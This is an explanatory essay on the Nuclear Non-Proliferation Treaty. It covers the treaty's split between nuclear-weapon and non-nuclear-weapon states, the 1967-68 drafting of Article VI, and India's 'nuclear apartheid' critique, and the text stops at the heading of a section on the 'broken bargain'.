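# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state and the charge of "nuclear apartheid"

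## What does the NPT allow and forbid to each class of state?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It divides its members into five states that already had nuclear weapons and all the others, which have promised never to get them. India and other critics call this "nuclear apartheid" because, in their view, the treaty gives a few states a permanent privilege and denies it to everyone else.

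Almost every country belongs to the NPT. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties at 191. The treaty is short, with a preamble and eleven articles, and the full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

Comparing China and India shows what the articles mean for each class of state. China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, and India did so in 1974. They are neighbours and rivals, and both have nuclear arsenals today, but their positions under the NPT are very different.

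### The cut-off date

Article IX, paragraph 3 of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Any other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The United States qualified by testing a nuclear device in 1945, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds) in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. No other state could qualify, because the cut-off had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

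The treaty classifies states by what they did before 1967, regardless of what they have now. If Britain dismantled all its warheads, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and the ban on acquiring weapons would still not apply to it. India has declared its weapons since 1998, but it would enter the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, in the same class as Fiji. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, nuclear-armed state, for any country that has the weapons, whatever its treaty status. The nine nuclear-armed states are the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

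### Weapons: Articles I and II

Article I bars China only from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. China can build more warheads, improve them and put them on new missiles without breaching the article. It could also help another of the five nuclear-weapon states design bombs, because the ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states.

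Article II would bind India, if it joined, far more tightly. India would have to undertake not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid it by describing an explosion as peaceful, as India described its 1974 test. In exchange, Article V offered non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of any peaceful nuclear explosions, but not the devices themselves, at a charge that excluded the cost of research.

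India would have to disarm to join the treaty. Article II does not contain the word "possess", so a lawyer might argue that India could accede and keep its existing warheads if it promised to make no more. But an arsenal needs replacement parts and eventually replacement warheads, which India could no longer make or buy, and Article III would bring in inspectors to check that no nuclear material goes to weapons. South Africa likewise dismantled its small arsenal before it acceded in 1991.

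India would have given up less by joining at the start, when it had no bomb and would have lost only the option of building one. It still abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, one of 21 states to do so according to the list that the IAEA published with the treaty's text. France also abstained, but it could join later without disarming, and both it and China acceded in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states with their arsenals intact.

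### Inspection and peaceful use: Articles III and IV

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. Talks on a safeguards agreement had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day of joining for states that joined later, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks.

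This has led to a system with a different type of agreement for each kind of state, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Non-nuclear-weapon states have comprehensive agreements. Nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which China, for instance, decides which of its facilities to offer for safeguards. States outside the treaty have item-specific agreements, which cover only particular plants and materials.

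India has an agreement of this last type, so its inspection arrangements are already closer to China's than to Japan's or Brazil's, and it would lose that position if it joined the treaty. The IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful activities in 2024, but this finding covers nothing else in those countries. The system is also incomplete among the non-nuclear-weapon parties it was meant for. By the IAEA's count, three of them had still not brought a comprehensive agreement into force on 30 June 2025.

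One paragraph of Article III binds both classes. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any state other than the five nuclear-weapon states unless the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. The rule also covers sales to states outside the treaty, so it applies when India buys uranium abroad, even though India never signed.

Article IV appears to treat the two classes most equally. All parties have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and all undertake to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information. The right must be exercised in conformity with Articles I and II, but Article II binds only the non-nuclear-weapon states, so this condition restricts them more. Article IV doesn't mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material,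 and governments have argued for years over whether the right covers it. The dispute makes no practical difference to China, which may lawfully enrich uranium for bombs.

### Disarmament: Article VI

Articles I to III deal with horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Article VI is the only operative article that bears on vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals.

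Under Article VI, each party promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective steps to stop the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on steps towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty under which all states would give up their other arms too. The wording is looser than that of Article III, which sets deadlines of 180 days and eighteen months. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors, and "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. The duty falls on every party, so India would take it on by joining, as Fiji has. Lawyers still dispute how much it requires.

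Vertical proliferation continues. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 9,745 warheads were available for use at the beginning of 2026, 141 more than a year earlier and 473 more than at the low point in 2017. China accounts for a good part of the growth. Sethi and Samudra of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network estimate in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026) that it has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. None of those warheads breaches Articles I to III, whereas India's first warhead would have breached Article II if India had joined the treaty in 1970.

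### Changing the rules, and leaving: Articles VIII and X

A party that dislikes these terms can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties (64, if there are 191) can force a conference to consider it. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal is circulated. A majority that includes these same states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

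China therefore has a permanent veto over any change to the treaty. Brazil also has a veto, but only while it sits on the Board. Moving the 1967 date so that India could join as a nuclear-weapon state would require the consent of China and the other four nuclear-weapon states. India, as a non-party, could neither propose the change nor vote on it.

The five had no such veto over how long the treaty would last. Article X let a simple majority of the parties decide, after twenty-five years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The parties disagree about whether this also lets the five keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely. An early draft at the 2026 Review Conference, the latest of the parties' roughly five-yearly meetings to assess the treaty, included the principle that it does not. According to the United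 Nations account, the last draft omitted that principle.

Article X gives parties in both classes the same formal right to leave the treaty. A state must first decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must then give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. The Council is not neutral between the two classes, because its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states.

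Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon party that the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, is considering withdrawing from the treaty. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided and that its choice would depend on Washington's behaviour. By mid-November members of parliament were debating an exit, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

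### Three inequalities

"The treaty is unequal" can mean several things, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Most people who accuse the treaty of "nuclear apartheid" have possession in mind. China has nuclear weapons and breaks no specific ban by keeping them, while a non-nuclear-weapon state would break Article II by building one. No article grants the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their arsenals, but the ban on the other states doesn't apply to them. This inequality would end only if the five disarmed or every state were allowed nuclear weapons.

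Unequal inspection is a separate complaint from unequal possession of nuclear weapons, and it has a different remedy. The five nuclear-weapon states could accept comprehensive safeguards on all their civil reactors and fuel plants without giving up any warheads. The operator of a German or Brazilian plant could then no longer say that inspectors burden it and spare its competitors in China.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto amendments to the treaty, a power that could outlast the other two differences between the classes. The five would keep it even if they disarmed completely and opened every site to the IAEA, because Article VIII gives the veto to nuclear-weapon states and Article IX defines them as states that tested a nuclear device before 1967.

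This power has a limit. Review Conferences seek to adopt their final documents by consensus, which any party can withhold, so a non-nuclear-weapon state can help to stop a document even though it cannot get the treaty changed. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage. According to Sethi and Samudra, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, told reporters that nobody had blocked a consensus because there had been none to block.

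### Who is outside

Four members of the United Nations have never joined the NPT: India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and declared them. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though few doubt that it does. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has none. Hiroshima for Peace's *Chapter 2 Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists North Korea as "arguably" a fifth state outside the treaty.

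North Korea joined in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced the end of the suspension and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. The parties have never agreed on whether this was a valid withdrawal. The usual figure of 191 parties includes North Korea, whose withdrawal "remains legally contested" according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Hanson (2026), in a report for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, gives the total as 191 but also lists North Korea among the states outside the treaty, thus counting it as both a party and a non-party. That list also omits South Sudan.

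North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, declared during the 2026 conference that his country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn, 2026, *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*). The other parties used to have a common response. According to Asia News Network's *NPT members call for North Korea’s ‘concrete measures’ to abandon nukes*, the draft declaration of an earlier Review Conference said that North Korea could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state and called on it to return to the treaty without delay. In 2026, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea pressed for language calling on North Korea to give up its weapons. According to Sethi and Samudra, Russia objected that "this issue is closed", Iran supported Russia, and the final draft did not mention North Korea's weapons.

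Whether North Korea has left the treaty is disputed, but either way it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, because it first tested in 2006, thirty-nine years after the Article IX cutoff. If it is still a party, it is a non-nuclear-weapon state in open breach of Article II. If it has left, it is a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, like India, and could return only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, a condition India has refused.

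## Why did the treaty ban new arsenals but only promise disarmament?

Diplomats were arguing over two classes of state ten years before the NPT opened for signature. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. Argentina's delegate objected that Aiken's text would mean "giving legal sanction to the unequal situation" between a few powers and everyone else. Jules Moch of France, which tested its first bomb sixteen months later, said his country would not accept exclusion from the nuclear powers while those powers kept adding to their stockpiles. Both speeches appear in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a member of Egypt's delegation to the later treaty talks.

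Aiken had expected the objection. He argued that a state served its own vital interests better by voluntarily giving up the bomb than by adding to the danger of a war that could destroy civilisation. He wanted to tackle the spread of weapons before disarmament because talks on general disarmament were moving slowly and would probably fail if more countries acquired the bomb in the meantime.

### From the Irish resolution to the five principles

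The United States did not support Aiken in 1958. It was arranging to store nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, and a resolution against spreading such weapons would have hindered this. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), experts at the time worried about these arrangements and hardly at all about nuclear materials reaching states such as North Korea or Iran.

Ireland persisted, and on 4 December 1961 the Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes the agreement Ireland had in mind as a simple one. States with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on or help others build them, and states without them would promise not to receive or build them. These promises became the core of Articles I and II of the NPT. Neither required states with nuclear weapons to disarm, or even to stop building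 more.

In November 1965, a year after China's first test, the Assembly asked for more. The United States and the Soviet Union had each produced a draft treaty that summer and autumn, and the Assembly's resolution 2028 set out five principles for the negotiators to follow:

1. The treaty should have no loopholes that would let nuclear or non-nuclear powers proliferate, directly or indirectly.
2. It should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
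3. It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and more particularly nuclear disarmament.
4. It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
5. It should leave groups of states free to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons.

Some of this wording was ambiguous, which probably made it easier to vote for. The first principle forbids the nuclear powers to build more bombs if "proliferate" covers vertical as well as horizontal proliferation, but sets no limit on their arsenals if it covers only the horizontal kind.

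"Balance" was equally open to interpretation. Shaker, who arranged his study by the five principles, puts peaceful nuclear technology and security guarantees under "balance" and discusses the disarmament article separately, under the third principle. On that scheme, the nuclear powers could offer reactors and promises of protection in return for the ban, whereas India's delegates thought those powers should accept limits on their own weapons.

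### Disarmament in the preamble

The negotiations took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee, a disarmament conference in Geneva co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. Eight of its members were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to take its seat and China had none, so two of the five future nuclear-weapon states took no part in the drafting there.

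Serious bargaining could not begin until late 1966, when the superpowers settled their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. Washington then had to persuade its allies, some of whom disliked the treaty as much as the non-aligned states did. In February 1967 Italy asked for the right to leave after the first review conference if disarmament had made no progress. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, said that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. In a follow-up message to Rome, Washington wrote that states should join out of national interest and should not seek "compensation" in the form of disarmament by the nuclear powers. The message is in an internal American history of the talks, declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018).

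In private, American officials understood the complaint. Henry Owen, Rusk's head of policy planning, wrote in an April 1967 memorandum of the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". He suggested strengthening the preamble and reconsidering old American disarmament proposals. Burr (2018) published the memorandum, along with many of the cables from Geneva, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*.

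On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts, each with a preamble and eight articles. None of the articles dealt with disarmament. Articles I and II were essentially those of the final treaty, while Article III, on safeguards, was blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, the part of a treaty that states its aims and imposes no separate duties. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a yearbook chapter on the 1967 talks, says the parties declared their intention to end the nuclear arms race "at the earliest possible date" and their desire to make it easier to stop producing nuclear weapons, under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Such a treaty would cover armies, tanks and aircraft as well as nuclear weapons, and according to Burr both superpowers thought it virtually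 impossible to negotiate. They had therefore tied even this stated desire to an agreement that neither expected to reach.

### Trivedi's speech

V. C. Trivedi, India's ambassador to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, gave his government's view on 28 September, in a speech printed in the Committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). India had reasons for its stand that Trivedi did not mention (Harries notes that it was already moving towards a weapon of its own), but his argument can be judged without them.

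Trivedi began by recalling that British and French delegates had once told a UN sub-committee that more countries would make nuclear weapons unless the existing nuclear powers stopped making them. He said this was exactly what had happened. Until recently, the United States had also wanted to begin with a halt to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. India was asking the nuclear powers to return to a position several of them had taken before.

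On resolution 2028, Trivedi said that the non-aligned states cared most about balance and about a step towards disarmament. He found no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", the platitude being the preamble. To show how little such language achieved, he cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its preamble had promised to seek an end to all tests, but after four years the world was further from that goal than before.

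Trivedi's main proposal needed only a small change of wording. Article II of the draft forbade "each non-nuclear-weapon State" to make nuclear weapons, and he wanted it to forbid each state party to make them "henceforth". The United States and the Soviet Union would have had to stop production on the day the treaty took effect for them, but they could have kept the bombs they already had, an arrangement lawyers call grandfathering. Trivedi admitted that his treaty would freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level and would not remove it. Some states would still have had nuclear weapons and others would not, but the same rule would have bound them all from then on.

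Trivedi wanted inspection controls to be "universal, objective and non-discriminatory". He suggested concentrating them on the plants that produce bomb material, arguing that uranium mines and reactors were no military danger by themselves. India would accept stricter controls if others preferred them, provided they applied to every state. He added that if suspicion was to guide the inspectors, states with nuclear weapons deserved more of it than those without.

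He asked for little on disarmament itself. He said a specific programme would be ideal but the nuclear powers were not ready for one, so he suggested an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures. Nine days earlier Mexico had proposed something firmer, a duty to negotiate. India insisted on a halt to production, a much more limited demand than the timetable for abolition that the line about the platitude might suggest on its own. Inspectors could also check a halt to production, unlike a resolve to disarm.

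Trivedi also criticised parts of the draft that had little to do with balance. He wanted the treaty to exempt peaceful nuclear explosives from its ban so that states like India could develop them. He also noticed that Article I did not forbid one nuclear-weapon state to help another make weapons. He said this was perhaps only a drafting error and easy to correct, but the gap is still in Article I.

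### The answer: no treaty at all

Harries reports that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made clear to India and Sweden that a treaty on India's terms would never come into being. Sweden had proposed a package of the NPT, a complete test ban and an end to the production of fissile material. Washington urged the Committee not to jeopardise a "realistic agreement". The American history dismisses India's proposals in passing as "obviously unacceptable".

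In his speech, Trivedi had answered the claim that it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to limit their own weapons. If so, he said, it was equally unrealistic to expect non-nuclear states to be enthusiastic about a treaty that limited only their weapons.

The superpowers correctly predicted that an equal treaty was impossible, but their own refusal made it so. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a complete test ban, and Moscow refused to let inspectors onto its soil to check one.

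The superpowers had a better argument, which was that France and China were not taking part. Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in September 1967 that this made it hard to move forward on disarmament. A production halt in the NPT would have bound the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, while France and China could have gone on building until they joined in 1992. That was a reason to refuse a complete and permanent halt, but it hardly explains why the August drafts contained no operative duty on disarmament, not even a duty to talk.

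Disagreement among the non-aligned states did more damage to India's case. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, told the Committee that demanding specific disarmament measures in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". By February 1968 Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, had conceded that a list of measures would be counterproductive. Neither country had a nuclear arsenal to protect, and both seem to have decided that an unequal treaty was safer for them than no treaty.

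### How Article VI got its wording

Castañeda presented his disarmament article on 19 September 1967. Under it, each nuclear-weapon state would undertake to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on subjects ranging from a complete test ban to the destruction of all nuclear stockpiles. He called this an "imperfect obligation", because a state can promise to negotiate but cannot promise that others will agree. Adrian Fisher, the American delegate, then told the Committee about his country's plan for a limited anti-missile system. A Mexican diplomat reported that the non-aligned delegates took the plan as a sign that the nuclear powers would go on arming themselves without limit while the treaty restricted everyone else.

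American officials had hoped to confine disarmament to the preamble. Archibald Alexander, acting head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, advised Rusk on 22 September that an operative article would raise the problem of verification and "would be non-negotiable". The delegation in Geneva saw that it could not maintain this position, because nearly all the non-aligned members and the allies would press for an article. Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, began rewriting the Mexican text. Roshchin, the more relaxed of the two, said the superpowers would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway, so it would do no harm to write that into the treaty.

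The successive versions below come from Burr's documents and the American history. All of them also mention a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

| Date | Source of the text | Who is to negotiate | On what | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1967 | US and Soviet drafts, preamble only | Nobody: the parties state aims | The arms race and nuclear stockpiles | Arms race: "earliest possible date" |
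| 19 September 1967 | Mexico | Nuclear-weapon states | Test ban, end of production, destruction of stockpiles and delivery systems | "All speed and perseverance" |
| 2 October 1967 | Roshchin | Nuclear-weapon states | The arms race and nuclear disarmament | "All speed and perseverance" |
| 5 October 1967 | Washington | All parties | "Verifiable" agreements on the arms race and disarmament | Not stated |
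| 16 October 1967 | US text that the Soviet delegation accepted | All parties | "Effective measures" on the arms race and disarmament | Not stated |
| March 1968 | Final Article VI | All parties | "Effective measures" on the arms race and nuclear disarmament | Arms race: "at an early date" |

The cables explain several of these changes. The list of measures was dropped first, because Fisher thought the two superpowers would never agree on one. The American delegation warned Washington that other states might cite "all speed" at a review conference "to charge nuclear powers with failure [to] fulfill their obligations", and Washington left the phrase out of its redraft. American officials thus foresaw the argument over broken promises that has gone on since the 1970s, and they removed some of the wording their critics could have used.

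The Soviet side struck out "verifiable" because Roshchin's delegation feared that the word would make non-nuclear states suspicious, and one purpose of the article was "to make points" with them. "Nuclear disarmament" became "disarmament" because the United States would not endorse nuclear disarmament on its own. The Western allies relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and Fisher said that the United States would have great difficulty supporting the abolition of those weapons before general disarmament.

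The duty also moved from the nuclear-weapon states to "each of the Parties", so the article no longer singled out the states that had arsenals.

Myrdal got the disarmament pledge partly restored. On 8 February 1968 she told the Committee that the obligations of the nuclear-weapon states had become considerably weaker since the Mexican draft. She asked for the words "at an early date" to be included and for "nuclear" to be put back before "disarmament". The State Department was pleased by her moderation and told its delegation that it was accepting the Swedish changes mainly to win non-aligned support for the treaty. Moscow agreed on 10 March, and the superpowers submitted a joint draft the next day.

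### Protection in place of disarmament

The non-nuclear states also wanted some protection from nuclear-armed countries in return for doing without nuclear weapons themselves. India felt this most strongly because China, a hostile nuclear neighbour, tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

The delegations disagreed about how to protect non-nuclear states. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had none on their territory. Most of the non-aligned members liked this or something similar, but the United States, which had nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany, did not. India privately thought the pledge irrelevant to the threat from China, which was not going to sign the treaty. India wanted a promise of help, which American officials described as a "contingent alliance" that would still let India call itself non-aligned.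 Nigeria proposed a treaty article obliging the nuclear powers to help any non-nuclear state under nuclear attack or threat.

The superpowers kept security assurances out of the NPT and dealt with them in Security Council resolution 255, of 19 June 1968. The Council recognised that it would have to act immediately under the UN Charter if a non-nuclear-weapon state was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the declared intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to provide or support immediate assistance to any non-nuclear party to the treaty that was a victim of such aggression. The resolution passed by ten votes to none, with India, Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan abstaining.

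The guarantee was thin because any help had to accord with the Charter, which the three powers were already bound to uphold, and each permanent member could veto action by the Council. Beijing gained that veto in 1971, when it took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan, and could then block the Council's response to a Chinese attack. In September 1967, Trivedi had told the Committee that assurances "are not the same thing as security". He thought the first step should be to stop the arsenals from growing, and that guarantees against the existing weapons could come afterwards.

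### The vote

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. Brazil and India had told the other non-aligned delegations the previous September that Mexico's amendments did not go far enough.

Trivedi had said that non-nuclear states would not be enthusiastic about a discriminatory treaty. A large majority of them voted for it, though perhaps without enthusiasm.

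### Was disarmament the price of the ban?

Non-nuclear states often describe the NPT as a bargain in which they gave up the bomb and the nuclear powers agreed to disarm. The drafting supports part of that description. The United States and the Soviet Union at first left disarmament out of the articles, then added it because they needed votes, which is good evidence that it was a concession made in exchange for support. Harries thinks that getting enough signatures without Article VI would have been exceptionally difficult, and perhaps impossible. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

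According to *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers*, British files show relatively little concern with Article VI among the negotiators, who spent far more effort on NATO's nuclear arrangements and on safeguards. But British officials were handling the disputes that mattered most to Britain and its allies. The American cables on the Mexican article, by contrast, show weeks of work over single words.

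But the non-nuclear states knew they had obtained only a promise to negotiate. India, Sweden and others had tried to link the ban to specific disarmament measures, and the superpowers had refused. Italy and later Sweden also failed to make a lack of progress on disarmament a ground for leaving the treaty. If a non-nuclear state considers Article VI broken, the final text gives it no agreed measure of performance to cite and no clause that expressly releases it from Article II.

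The treaty's review conferences gave the non-nuclear states a regular occasion to complain. British officials, trying to persuade West Germany to accept the treaty, said the conferences would let these states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a conference found progress unsatisfactory, but the treaty has no provision for that.

The treaty therefore exchanged the ban for a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, and the ban does not lapse if disarmament itself fails to arrive. The duty is more than an aspiration, because the negotiators deliberately moved it from the preamble into a binding article. The tactical motives in the cables do not weaken it, since a government that signs a promise to win votes has still made the promise. Harries adds that Article VI was also a political signal to the non-nuclear states that the inequality was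 meant to be temporary.

The non-nuclear states also had one real source of leverage, the threat not to renew the treaty. The August 1967 drafts would have made it permanent, but objections from Italy, West Germany and others cut its first term to twenty-five years. The non-nuclear states gave up this leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

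## What does the charge of "nuclear apartheid" claim, and which parts of it hold?

India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, brought the word "apartheid" into the Geneva talks on 23 May 1967, three months before the superpowers submitted their drafts of the treaty. He said that civil nuclear powers, by which he seems to have meant states with reactors but no bombs, could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, quotes the sentence from the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final verbatim record of the 298th meeting* (1967). Trivedi was defending civil technology, but most critics now use the phrase for the division over weapons, which he said such states could tolerate.

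*NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence institute IDSA, credits the phrase to another diplomat, M. A. Husain, and cites both the May 1967 meeting and one on 27 February 1968. Husain cannot have given the earlier speech, because Trivedi spoke for India in June and September 1967, and a delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament welcomed Husain as a newcomer on 23 January 1968. Husain probably gave the February speech, since the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968) lists him as India's delegate that March. *NPT@50* cites the two meetings together for two phrases, "atomic apartheid" and "atomic commercial super-monopoly", so it is unclear whether Husain repeated the first or used only the second.

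The word "apartheid" had particular force for India's partners. In 1955 the Bandung Conference of Asian and African states had condemned racial discrimination, particularly in South Africa, and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. Hamidi argues that the word let India join the two causes in one phrase.

### The complaint about peaceful explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear blasts for large construction projects. Brazil's delegate listed canals, links between river basins, and the recovery of oil and gas as possible uses. According to Shaker, the delegate compared a ban on nuclear explosive devices to asking peaceful countries to give up industrial explosives. Trivedi used the example of Switzerland, which made no cars but would not sign away the right to make them.

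But any nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, whereas a car factory is not an arsenal. William Foster, the American delegate, said a similar Latin American treaty ruled out peaceful blasts unless someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, which nobody has done. Trivedi offered to put peaceful devices under universal inspection, but inspectors could only have counted them. Husain himself, in a private note of April 1968 that IDSA quotes, called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". The United States gave up its own programme of peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1970s.

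The original complaint therefore fails, at least for explosives. It has more merit for reactor fuel technology, which Iran's president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was talking about when he condemned "nuclear apartheid" in 2005.

### Singh's essay

Trivedi applied the phrase to weapons thirty-one years before Jaswant Singh, though only to say that such an apartheid was tolerable. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* suggests that Singh may have been the first to apply it to weapons, but he was instead the first prominent Indian official to base a case for the bomb on it.

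Jaswant Singh was senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, when India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Singh (1998) defended the tests on grounds of security. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and had since helped Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. He also wrote that the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states legitimate for ever.

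Singh used the phrase in a passage about alliances, where he described which parts of the world nuclear weapons protected. He included everyone "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea, Australasia and China itself, and left out only Africa and southern Asia. He called these differing standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". His complaint was therefore wider than the treaty's two classes, because he counted Germany and Japan among the privileged even though both are non-nuclear-weapon states.

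Singh moved quickly between several complaints, as most people who use the phrase do. They are easier to judge separately.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary legal status | States should have different rights only if they differ in some relevant way. Having tested a bomb before 1967 is not a relevant difference. | The treaty's two classes are unjust. |
| Broken bargain | Non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. | The nuclear-weapon states cannot fairly hold the others to their side. |
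| Unequal security | All states have an equal claim to security. The five and their allies rely on nuclear weapons for theirs. | Either every state may rely on them or none may. |
| Racial or colonial hierarchy | Western governments trust their own bombs and fear the same bombs in Asian or African hands. Only colonial assumptions explain the difference. | The nuclear order is a racial hierarchy. |

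### Arbitrary legal status

Any ban on something that some states already have needs a cut-off date, and 1 January 1967 was a reasonable one if the aim was to stop at five. The date is much harder to defend as a permanent test of which states have which rights. Trivedi's proposed ban on all new production would also have had a cut-off date, but it would not have created two permanent classes of state. He told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the superpowers' approach gave a small group of states "a tacit licence" to enlarge their arsenals, and also objected to the veto over amendments.

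Defenders of the treaty usually reply that the non-nuclear states consented. Sovereign governments signed the treaty and extended it in 1995, and any of them may leave on three months' notice. Many also did not feel demeaned. Hamidi found in the Geneva records that Brazil and Sweden liked to call themselves "non-nuclear powers", and that Poland's delegate denied that non-nuclear status was discriminatory, though Poland was a Soviet ally and had reason to be agreeable. Hamidi thinks that by taking pride in the category, these states strengthened the hierarchy they meant to resist.

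Consent explains why the treaty binds its members and is good evidence that they expected to be safer inside it than outside, but it doesn't make the terms fair. The superpowers had told India and Sweden that no equal treaty was on offer, and someone who takes a badly paid job because there is no other can still complain about the wage they agreed to. Sweden took roughly this position. In the 1970s its delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which had replaced the Eighteen-Nation Committee, that the NPT was "discriminatory by nature" but that the whole world should support it. The Soviet delegate had complained that attacks on the treaty weakened it, and Sweden answered that everyone already knew it was discriminatory and that saying so did no damage.

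India never consented to the treaty, so nobody can invoke the treaty's terms against it. For the same reason, India is not bound by Article II and cannot claim to be a victim of it. India can complain only about measures that others impose on it from outside, such as the conditions on nuclear trade.

The charge of arbitrary status therefore holds against the permanence of the two classes and the veto that goes with them, but not against having a cut-off at all.

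### The broken bargain

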